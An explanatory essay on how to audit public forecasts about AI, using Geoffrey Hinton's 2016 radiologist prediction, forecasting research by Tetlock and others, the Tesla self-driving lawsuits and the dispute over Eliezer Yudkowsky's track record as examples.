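# Auditing AI predictions by prominent figures: why the check comes late and how to do it

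## Why a forecast about AI cannot be checked when it is made

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) often predict in public which jobs it will take over, or when it will match human ability. Investors, governments and students choosing a career act on these forecasts years before anyone can know whether they were right. An audit is a documented check of a forecaster's statements against what happened, with enough detail that another person could repeat it. It needs forecasts with settled outcomes, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the shortage of these among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

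### The parts of a forecast

For an auditor, a forecast is a statement about the future that a named person made on a known date. It needs a claim about an event or state of the world and a deadline by which the claim should hold. The time between the statement and the deadline is the horizon. A careful speaker also gives a probability. A 70% forecast allows a 30% chance that the event will not happen, so one miss proves little, and auditors need scoring rules that work across many forecasts.

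Resolution is the decision that a forecast came true, did not, or cannot be judged. Two people will reliably reach the same decision only if they share resolution criteria, which are a written test with a measure, a threshold, a date and a data source.

Suppose a hospital director announces on 1 March 2027 that there is a 70% chance her hospital will have fewer than 20 radiologists on its payroll on 1 March 2030. The forecast's horizon is three years, and its resolution is a count of the radiologists on the payroll on the final day. Prominent people rarely make predictions about AI this specific.

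### Three causes of delay

Nobody can check even the director's forecast on the day she makes it, because the deadline is in the future. People can check it once the deadline passes, but the wait for a forecast about AI can be long. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047.

A deadline can also pass without settling a forecast, because the evidence is held inside companies or takes years to collect. Such a forecast can be checked later only if somebody releases the documents or runs the study. At the start of 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast that the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might join the workforce that year. Checking this requires knowing what happened inside firms. On 28 August 2026, almost eight months after the deadline, AI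 Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the news page of a public register of AI forecasts, logged that journalists at Ars Technica had seen a report on Meta's abandoned effort to replace workers with agents, which included plans to cut some teams by 60%. One company's failure does not settle Altman's forecast, but settling it would take evidence of this kind, which outsiders could not see at the deadline.

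Loose wording is a worse problem, because waiting does not fix it. If the speaker never specified what would count as the forecast coming true, people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether it did. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour, which requires firms to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them, was 2116. That was 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform humans at every task. A promise that AI "will do our jobs" by 2050 could therefore be right if it means that machines will be able to do the work, but two generations too early if it means that firms will have fully automated it.

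Better definitions would not end all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions about timing. But if they agree on a definition, they can eventually compare their forecasts with the outcome and see whose was closer.

### Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists

All of these delays applied to a 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. On 27 October that year, he sat on a panel at a machine learning conference that Creative Destruction Lab held at the university's Rotman School of Management. He compared radiologists, the physicians who read X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff and has not yet looked down.

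The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, heard Hinton say that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton's reason was that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", which he called "just completely obvious". Deep learning is the training of large neural networks on many examples. Hinton then allowed for a longer timeline. The quotation in The New Republic ends, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

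There is no doubt that Hinton made the remark, or about when he made it. The deadline is 27 October 2021, with a fallback five years later. He gave no probability, and "completely obvious" is hard to reconcile with "might be 10 years". The claim is the hardest part to identify because the remark contains two. Gans separates the prediction that AI will take over the diagnostic task from the prescription that medical schools should stop training people for the job. A prescription cannot turn out true or false, but this one depends on a second, unstated forecast that hospitals would soon need no new radiologists.

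#### What a listener could examine in 2016

Listeners could examine the reasoning behind the forecast, and it was good. Deep learning had recently made great progress in recognising images, and a program can learn from far more scans than a physician sees in a career. Gans found the argument compelling at the time, and he recalls no pushback from the other researchers on stage.

The weak step was concluding that radiologists would not be needed because machines could read scans. A listener could have found that too by asking what else radiologists do, since diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. In their later book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors listed five roles that humans would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overriding the machine when they had information it lacked.

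People could also examine Hinton's interests. A University of Toronto profile describes him as a professor who also worked for Google and was passionate about deep learning in health care, partly because he had lost his first wife to ovarian cancer. This background is a reason to expect some enthusiasm, but not to think he was wrong.

Hinton's past record offered less. When someone later asked about it in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one reader could name only his remark about radiologists.

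A month after the panel, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital gave the opposite forecast in a lecture at the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting. RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reports that he expected AI to augment radiologists, not make them obsolete. As a leader in the profession under threat, he too had a stake in the matter. Both experts were qualified and had plausible arguments. Close study might have moved a listener towards one or the other, but only the outcome could show which was right.

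#### October 2021

By the five-year deadline, the answer was fairly clear for breast screening, a task that suits AI because the reader looks for a single disease in a standard image. A review in the *British Medical Journal* that year covered studies of 36 AI systems. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* reports that 94% of them were less accurate than one radiologist, and that they raised too many false alarms to replace the second human reader that screening programmes use. If deep learning was not yet better than radiologists at this task, it had not overtaken them in general.

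Hinton's forecast looked more accurate for a while because fear of AI kept students out of radiology. In 2020, only 41% of US radiology training places went to graduates of American medical schools, according to the physician Robert Wachter in *Premature Autopsy*. Hospitals were still hiring, so the low figure did not show a falling need for radiologists. By 2024, the number of US students choosing the field had nearly doubled.

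Stronger evidence on accuracy arrived after the deadline. Wachter describes a 2023 Swedish trial with roughly 80,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI read it first, then one radiologist signed off the scans that looked harmless and the usual two read the suspicious ones. Screening with AI detected 20% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%. But the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, so it did not test whether AI alone does better, as Hinton had forecast.

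#### October 2026

By the fallback date, how well AI read scans compared with radiologists depended on the test. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and general-purpose chatbots on 50 difficult cases. The radiologists got 83% right, the trainees 45%, and the best chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%.

On 18 September 2026, less than six weeks before the ten years were up, a team from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a Zhejiang University hospital published a very different result in *Science*. Their system, DAMO RADAR, reads only CT scans of the abdomen, but can identify 146 conditions there. 澎湃新闻's Chinese news report *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) describes a comparison in which the system and 26 radiologists judged scans from the same 300 patients. On average, the system did better than 23 of the radiologists. The other three, all senior, did slightly better than the system.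 In a clinic, the radiologists would also have had the patient's history and laboratory results, and the developers do not offer the system as a replacement for the physician's final diagnosis.

*RADAR* also weakens a standard explanation of why Hinton's prediction failed. Gans and Wachter stress that most radiology programs detect one condition in one type of image, whereas a radiologist has to look for everything at once. The abstract of *RADAR* describes a single model that learned from more than 400,000 scans and their written reports, without manual labelling. At least for the abdomen, programs are no longer limited to detecting one condition.

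Hinton spoke of deep learning, not chatbots, so the best purpose-built system is the fairer test of his forecast. By that test, the forecast had failed after five years. After ten, it had come true for some kinds of scan but remained unproven for the full range. Others will judge it differently, and nothing he said in 2016 rules out their readings. People even dispute what AI does in radiology now. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commented on the specialty in 2026, a Texas radiologist replied that the most technical part of the job "hasn't meaningfully changed" (Radiology Business, *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty*).

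The implied forecast, that hospitals would need no new radiologists, is far easier to check. It was wrong after both five and ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and that employers had 7,469 open postings in May 2026. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, hospitals would now have none of the radiologists who began training after he gave it.

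Some of the evidence people cite about a forecast doesn't test it. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites Hinton's remark alongside a shortage of about 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. Those staff are technologists, who take the images, while Hinton's forecast was about the physicians who read them.

Rising workloads and payment rules help explain why hospitals want more radiologists even though software reads scans this well. In the DAMO test, AI assistance cut radiologists' reading time by 30.7%. If reading is a third of the job, that frees roughly a tenth of the working day. But radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, which is more than enough to fill the time saved. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician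 makes the final reading. Hinton's defenders can fairly say that such a rule would keep radiologists in work even if the software were better, so their continued employment does not refute his claim about accuracy. Equally, a high test score does not show that a hospital can do without its radiologists.

#### Hinton's own account

According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called his forecast about radiologists "a bad prediction". He said that cheaper readings had led to more scans, not fewer radiologists, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist,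 disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans.

By then he remembered the remark differently. He recalled forecasting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years, but in 2016 he had spoken about who would read them better, not who would do the work. He also remembered "just a lecture at a hospital", although the best-known version comes from a public conference and is on video. An auditor therefore needs the original words.

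The revised forecast is harder to test than the old one. Hinton now expects AI to do nearly all scan reading "in the end", which sets no deadline, so the forecast can never be proved wrong. When the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today, he said he did not know for sure. He came closest to giving a new date in an undated talk, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, where he said he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three. Tripling the original five years, counted from 2016, gives 2031.

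An audit deals with these difficulties in a fixed order. The auditor collects every forecast a person made in a chosen field and period, including the misses, then writes down what each one predicted and by what date, decides whether it happened, and scores the results. Finally, the auditor judges how much the score proves about the forecaster.

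## What the delay does to public judgement

Few people see an audit of the forecaster they are listening to. They judge a forecast on the day they hear it, by the speaker's reputation and the quality of the argument, and in Hinton's case both were excellent. The speaker also gets most of the rewards early, through news coverage, invitations, investment and recruits. If the forecast fails, it does so years later, and the speaker faces no consequences unless somebody remembers it and goes back to check.

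### Attention now, errors later

Even a quick and obvious miss can do little harm to a forecaster's reputation. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that a housing bust and a nasty recession were about to hit the United States. He was right, and it made him famous. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) lists some of his later forecasts. In January 2009 Roubini said that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he said that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115. Anyone could have checked these forecasts within months, yet journalists still sought him out and heads of state still asked for his advice.

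The economist Robin Hanson thinks that audiences mostly want things other than accuracy, such as clever commentary and a sense of association with impressive people. He argued this in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay by a journalist and a psychologist who study forecasting. A reporter told him that a large media firm in Washington had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers were not interested.

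Hanson sees a similar pattern inside companies. He says firms often prefer managers who promise more than they can deliver, because such managers push their teams harder when they fall behind and get more done overall. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it suggests a reason to be careful with an executive's launch date, which may be a target for the staff as much as an estimate for the public.

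### How reputation changes what forecasters say

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models what a forecaster should say if she wants to look well informed. Forecasters predict a quantity that everyone will eventually observe, such as next year's economic growth. They share an estimate based on public information, and each also has some private evidence, which may be misleading. An honest forecaster reports a weighted average of the two, with more weight on whichever is more reliable.

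Suppose the public estimate is 2% growth, her private evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3%.

Suppose she wants clients to think her private evidence is good. If they believe her 3% is honest, they can work back to the 4% behind it and compare that with actual growth when the figures come out. She expects growth of only 3%, so she expects her evidence to look a point too high. She would rather the clients think it pointed to 3%, so she announces 2.5%.

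Concern for her reputation has led the forecaster to shift her forecast towards the consensus. Clients who understand this will stop taking her figures at face value, so she can no longer tell them everything she knows. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's simplest case, she can credibly say only whether growth will be high or low. A laboratory test by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, supports part of the theory. Participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, and so when there was less of a consensus to follow.

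A contest has the opposite effect. If only the closest forecast wins, a forecaster near the public estimate has to share any victory with the many others near it. She has fewer rivals further out, so she can gain by giving up a little accuracy. If very many competitors all reason this way, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula gives a forecast of about 3.2% in this example. They cite studies of professional forecasters whose errors fit the contest model better than the honest model. When those forecasts were high, they tended to be too high.

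The forecaster in the reputation model is cautious because clients will soon compare her evidence with the truth. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast this with earlier work by Prendergast and Stole on managers who know how able they are and whose audience never sees the outcome. Those managers exaggerate, because a better-informed person should depart further from the common view, so a bold statement looks like a sign of talent. Someone making a 20-year forecast about AI is in much the same position as those managers, since the audience has to form its opinion long before the outcome.

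The model also leaves out forecasters who care how their listeners invest, as many AI executives do because they need investors. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) covers the bias this creates in the same framework as reputation and forecasting contests.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, in theory, clients can remedy this by committing in advance to judge forecasters only by the size of their errors. Our forecaster then does best by announcing her honest estimate of 3%.

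### Why a spectacular hit can come from a poor forecaster

Audiences seldom judge forecasters on their whole record. They remember who predicted a surprise, which favours reckless forecasters. In a group of 100 economists, ten might predict a crash every year, while the other 90 predict one only when they see strong evidence. If nine of those 90 predict a crash in the year one happens, 19 economists are right, but more than half of them would have predicted a crash in any year.

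Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, looked for this pattern in real forecasts, using the *Wall Street Journal*'s six-monthly survey of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. According to Keohane, they counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The economists with better records on extreme outcomes had worse records overall. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who called the most extreme outcomes correctly, six in all, missed the actual figures by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the others.

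Sung Won Sohn, then the head of a financial company, ranked first in the survey for 2005. He had visited a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, concluded that people must have money to spend, and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation while others were lowering theirs. In the two previous rounds he had finished 43rd and 49th out of 55. Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that people who overreact to a single signal make more extreme predictions, so they get more extreme predictions right.

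A critic on the trading blog Daily Speculations objects that three years is a short sample. He also finds the result unsurprising, since forecasters who often stray far from the average will have larger errors by chance. That could partly explain the correlation of 0.53 he quotes between the measure of extreme calls and average error. But his point is close to Denrell and Fang's argument that people who stray often have more hits and more misses, and that the public notices the hits.

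The short sample is a bigger problem. It contains at most seven rounds, and quite mild forecasts counted as "extreme". If economists expected 2% inflation on average, a forecast of 2.4% qualified. Forecasts that AI will replace most workers are far bolder, so the arithmetic applies to them better than the measurements do. Denrell also overstates his case in saying that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all". Nine of the 19 economists in the example had good evidence, though a listener can tell them from the other ten only by checking what they said in the years without a crash.

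### Fame and accuracy

Tetlock, the psychologist who wrote the essay with Gardner, ran a much longer study of experts, which he describes in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people, including government officials, professors and journalists. They volunteered on condition of anonymity and answered questions inside and outside their own fields.

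According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each one seemed. Three probabilities for each of 28,000 questions makes 84,000, which probably explains why other accounts, such as WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, give a total of more than 82,000 predictions.

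The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. Philip Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

Experts with the biggest media profiles tended to forecast less accurately than little-known colleagues. *The Limits of Expertise*, from The Scholar's Stage, quotes Tetlock's finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than those who worked far from the limelight. The participants were anonymous, so a bold answer to Tetlock would have brought them no publicity. Their overconfidence was therefore probably sincere and not just put on for television.

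Tetlock's best explanation is a difference in thinking style. The group he called hedgehogs, after an old saying that the hedgehog knows one big thing, applied a single idea to many subjects and were more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources, often said "maybe", and forecast better. Hanson adds that audiences can more easily understand and classify hedgehogs, which would help them become famous. But fame could also produce overconfidence, and Tetlock's comparison does not show which comes first.

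In *Tackling Tetlock*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan challenges the main result by pointing out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions experts would find too easy. Experts would comfortably beat random guessing if asked, for example, whether a stable democracy will still hold elections next year. Caplan is right that the study does not show experts to be ignorant. His objection weakens the result on fame much less, because famous and obscure experts both faced hard questions.

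Another economist, John Cochrane, defended the hedgehogs in his reply to Gardner and Tetlock. He distinguishes between forecasting what will happen and forecasting what a policy would cause, and thinks a few firm principles work better for the second task. His main example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would lead to stagflation, the combination of high inflation and a weak economy. Friedman was right, though the experts around him disagreed. The distinction is useful, but a celebrated success by a bold thinker is weak evidence for a style of forecasting, for the reason Denrell and Fang give.

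### What people say after a miss

Tetlock's experts rarely admitted they had been wrong. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”* quotes the critic Louis Menand's summary of their excuses: they had been "just off on timing", an improbable event had blindsided them, they had been almost right, or they had been "wrong for the right reasons".

Both American political camps used such excuses after the Cold War ended. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that liberals had feared President Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives had thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, but afterwards almost everybody felt vindicated. Conservatives, for example, said that their pressure had changed the system.

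Hinton's excuse that he got the timing wrong may yet prove true. But timing was most of what mattered to a student choosing a specialty in 2016. If that student trained as a radiologist and had a full career, the prediction would have been wrong for them even if AI replaced radiologists later.

People also apply these excuses only to their failed predictions. Tetlock summed this up in the subtitle of a 1998 paper, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". A forecaster who counts a near miss as half a success should also count a narrow hit as half a failure, but few do. A long horizon makes this habit easier to keep up, because more happens in the meantime that the forecaster can blame.

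#### Hindsight

Listeners have trouble judging old forecasts fairly even when the forecaster makes no excuses. After an event, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Another group, whose account also said that the British had won, gave it an average of 57%.

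Fischhoff told other groups different endings. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory an average probability of 38%, compared with 21% among students who read no ending. At most one of the endings could be true, but each group found the ending it had read more predictable than students who had read no ending did.

Tetlock's experts made the same kind of error about their own forecasts. Menand reports in *Everybody's an Expert* that after an event happened, they routinely misremembered how probable they had said it was. Hindsight bias therefore distorts how people judge both hits and misses. It makes a correct forecast look obvious, so a forecaster who had good reasons gets too little credit, and it makes a failed forecast look foolish even if it was sensible on the evidence of the time. The only protection is a record of what the person said, and how confidently,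 before anybody knew the outcome.

### What US law charges for a wrong forecast

Investors who lose money on an executive's forecast can sue, but in the United States they rarely win just because the forecast was wrong. Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995, partly because legislators feared that lawsuits over every missed forecast would stop companies from publishing projections. The act's "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, which include projections, plans and expectations, protects companies that already file public reports, and their executives, when private investors sue them.

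A company can get this protection by identifying a statement as forward-looking and attaching meaningful warnings about what could make the result differ. Even without such warnings, the investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. So executives are fairly safe if they sincerely believe their forecasts, even wildly optimistic ones.

Congress did not extend the protection to statements made in connection with an initial public offering, which is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Statements about the present do not qualify either. For example, an executive's claim that a car will drive itself next year could qualify as a forecast, but a claim that it can do so today would not.

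#### The suit over Tesla's self-driving statements

A group of Tesla investors tested these rules in a lawsuit over statements that the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had made about self-driving technology. According to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*, the investor Thomas Lamontagne filed the case in February 2023, and two employee benefit funds from Oakland County later took it over. They alleged that false statements between 2019 and 2023 had cost investors money.

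Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the suit on 30 September 2024. She found that most of the statements fell under the safe harbor, were too general to sue over, or were not false when Tesla and Musk made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). The investors had pointed out that Musk managed the company closely and made nearly $34 billion by selling Tesla shares during the period. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Shareholder Lawsuit Against Tesla, Musk Over Self-Driving Promises* (2024) reports that she found his close management did not show that he knew more than he let on, nor did the sales show that he was cashing out at other shareholders' expense.

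The investors appealed and lost again. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025 (Perera, 2025, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*), and by 9 January 2026 it had refused to rehear the case. The judges found that the investors had not properly alleged either that the statements were false or that the speakers had the required guilty state of mind (Mealey's, 2026, *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*).

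Other cases continued. In April 2026 Tesla asked a court to dismiss a newer investor suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*). Buyers of the cars are suing separately under California consumer law. A court allowed them to sue as a group, and *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim* (Mealey's, 2026) describes Tesla's March appeal against that decision.

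The judges who ruled for Tesla considered what the investors had alleged about the statements and about what the speakers knew at the time. They did not audit Musk's forecasts and did not have to grade each one against its deadline, so a forecaster can win in court despite a poor track record.

### Reasons to speak early anyway

A warning can be worth giving even if it will probably turn out wrong, so people should not keep quiet until they are sure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flood will do $100 million of damage to a town, and that $2 million of work would prevent the damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so the town should do the work, although the flood will probably not come. A person who gives ten such warnings about unrelated dangers should expect nine of the dangers not to occur, and will have been right to give all ten warnings. Some warnings also lead people to prevent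 the predicted harm.

Cochrane similarly argues for naming possible events and preparing for those that would hurt most. This defence works for someone who says "there is a 10% chance", but not for someone who says the flood is coming and then, when it doesn't come, calls the forecast a warning.

Punishing misses harshly also causes problems. In his University of Pennsylvania summary, Tetlock describes how critics attack intelligence agencies for missing a threat, such as the 9/11 attacks, and then for raising false alarms. Under that pressure, analysts may adjust their next estimate to avoid repeating their latest mistake, whatever the evidence suggests.

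Unstated predictions also have consequences. Gardner and Tetlock found no hint of the uprisings in the Middle East or the Japanese earthquake and tsunami in *The Economist*'s special issue on the year 2011. A reader who used it to plan the year was in effect planning for a calm Middle East, although nobody had explicitly forecast one. Similarly, a university that says nothing about AI and leaves its courses unchanged is betting that its graduates' jobs will not change much. If it is wrong, an auditor will have no quotation to cite against it.

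Sceptics have no stronger reason to be careful than enthusiasts. A critic who says that machines will not match people for 50 years can win readers and invitations now, and cannot be proved wrong soon unless machines match people earlier than that. If that happens, the critic can still blame bad timing or an improbable breakthrough. Public memory can also be unfair to sceptics. Denrell gives the example of people who thought that Elvis or the Beatles would fail. Their view was probably sensible on the evidence they had, but others dug up their remarks after the success, while hardly anyone looks for correct dismissals of forgotten bands.

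## Collecting the statements that make up a track record

A track record is all of a person's resolved forecasts in a stated field and period, both right and wrong. To collect one fairly, the auditor writes a sampling rule before looking at any outcomes. The rule specifies whose forecasts to collect, from which sources, over which years and on which subjects. The auditor then includes every statement that fits, however dull.

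For an imaginary chief executive, the rule might cover everything she said about the future abilities of AI in her shareholder letters, conference talks and social media posts from 2016 to 2021. Fixing the years prevents an auditor from starting the record just after an embarrassing prediction, and fixing the subject prevents a few safe predictions about next year's revenue from making a poor record on AI look better.

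The rule should also select forecasts by their deadlines, not by whether they have been settled. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true early, but it usually can't fail until 2030 is over. Suppose the executive made ten such forecasts and three have come true by 2026. If the auditor counts only settled forecasts, the executive scores three out of three.

### Choosing whom to audit

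Selection effects are distortions that arise when the forecasts someone examines are not typical of the forecasts people made. They can begin with the choice of person. When the forecasting organisation Sage asked online whose records it should check next, one reader said they could name Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, but admitted this would be because he disagreed with them and they expected his record to look bad. The reader suggested picking people more or less at random from those who had made AI predictions without becoming famous for them.

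Another way to limit the auditor's influence is to use a list that somebody else compiled. The programmer Dan Luu did this in 2022 to find out which methods of prediction work. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and published the names he dropped, with reasons. For example, the physicist Stephen Hawking's predictions were mostly too far in the future to grade, and all Luu could easily find from the artist Laurie Anderson was song lyrics that had allegedly foretold 9/11.

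None of the futurists Luu could score got more than 10% of their predictions right. For contrast, he added a few accurate forecasters from memory, including Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders of the 1990s, and concluded that deep knowledge of a subject helps. That may well be true, but he acknowledges that he chose the second group because he already thought they had been right. Experts who knew just as much and were wrong had little chance of being included. Luu mentions one of them, Steve Ballmer, also of Microsoft, who saw no chance of the iPhone winning a significant market share.

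### Lists of misses and lists of hits

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed statements that 30 people made between 1950 and 2025. Elon Musk made six of them, more than anyone else. An auditor can use the list to find statements, but not to work out a hit rate (the share of resolved forecasts that came true), because it includes only misses. Six misses would mean a hit rate of 25% for someone with eight resolved forecasts, but 90% for someone with 60. Someone who often makes forecasts about AI will also have more misses than an equally accurate person who rarely does.

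According to Keenable, only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic. This does not show that people who forecast AI are almost always too optimistic, because missing a deadline is mainly an optimist's mistake. If a sceptic says that something is 50 years away and it arrives in ten, the sceptic was wrong but missed no deadline. Sceptics who were right do not belong on the list.

The compilers say the list is not exhaustive and flag doubtful entries, such as a remark that Sam Altman hedged with "might". They also warn against reading too much into the entry for David Levy, who in 1978 won a bet that no computer would beat him at chess. He is on the list because he later extended the bet and lost.

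Forecasters who advertise themselves select their successes. Luu found that almost all of the futurists he reviewed made many predictions and then counted only the ones that came true. A futurist who makes 500 predictions with 4% accuracy still has 20 successes to advertise.

### Noticing only the winners

An auditor can also go wrong by starting with people who are already famous for being right. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no forecasts by flipping a coin. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one will. The chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 62%. Roughly ten others will get nine right. A journalist looking for someone who "saw it all coming" will interview one of these high scorers and never hear of the people who guessed the same way and scored worse.

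The winner's record is genuine, so rechecking the ten forecasts will not show that it came from luck. The auditor has to set aside the forecasts that made the person famous and grade the others. In the coin example, the winner would get five of the next ten calls right on average. Luu offers evidence of this kind for Steve Yegge, a software engineer he added from memory, who kept making accurate predictions after Luu first noticed him. Luu sampled Yegge's other posts but did not count every prediction in them, so this evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

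### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to popularise the idea that advanced AI could kill everybody, and by 2022 he was writing that this was virtually certain. In June that year, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. He supported this with six examples from Yudkowsky's past.

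Two of the statements were forecasts that had clearly failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In the third example, from a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with little computing power writing a program that could improve itself and would soon transform the world. Garfinkel thinks that later progress, which relied on huge amounts of computing power and data, counts heavily against this. But the scenario had no deadline, and Garfinkel treated it as overconfident rather than already wrong.

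The remaining examples were criticisms of Yudkowsky's reasoning. Garfinkel said that Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive, had relied too heavily on a later argument drawn from the mathematics of rational choice, and had never publicly taken account of his mixed record. Whether or not these criticisms are fair, an auditor could not include them in a hit rate because they are not forecasts.

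#### Was the selection fair?

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. In a footnote he wrote that cherry-picking is normally bad, but that he hoped it was fair when someone is already very highly respected and often draws attention to his successes.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected strongly to the method. He argued that most people who escaped such a list would do so only because they had never made big claims. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He also thought the method favoured people who say little, or who report a cautious average of everyone's opinions instead of their own view. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but even after correcting for that, he would take the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more seriously than almost anyone else's.

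Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker without being unusually good at estimating probabilities. He also compared early champions of an idea to the first person to take the COVID lab-leak theory seriously, who is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. This answers part of Ngo's objection, but not the complaint that a search for bad forecasts will make anyone who speaks boldly look bad.

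In reflections he posted after the discussion, Garfinkel explained that he had used the first examples that came to mind. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than people believed. He regretted not saying in the original post how he had chosen the examples, and accepted that readers could fairly call its central claim under-supported.

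The two clear misses show that Yudkowsky had made dramatic forecasts that were badly wrong. But in his conclusion, Garfinkel compared Yudkowsky with other researchers, whose old writings he had not searched in the same way.

#### Forecasts from a forecaster's youth

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and one critic compared it to a bad high school essay. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few young people decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then start an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He also thought the old forecast was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one about AI, which makes it more relevant than an ordinary youthful mistake.

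Yudkowsky had already disowned all his work from before 2003. Starting an audit in that year instead of 1999 would leave out both of the clear misses, so the starting year affects the result more than any grading decision. An auditor should choose the year before reading the forecasts, use the same career stage for everyone in a comparison, and report the early years separately so that readers can decide how much they matter.

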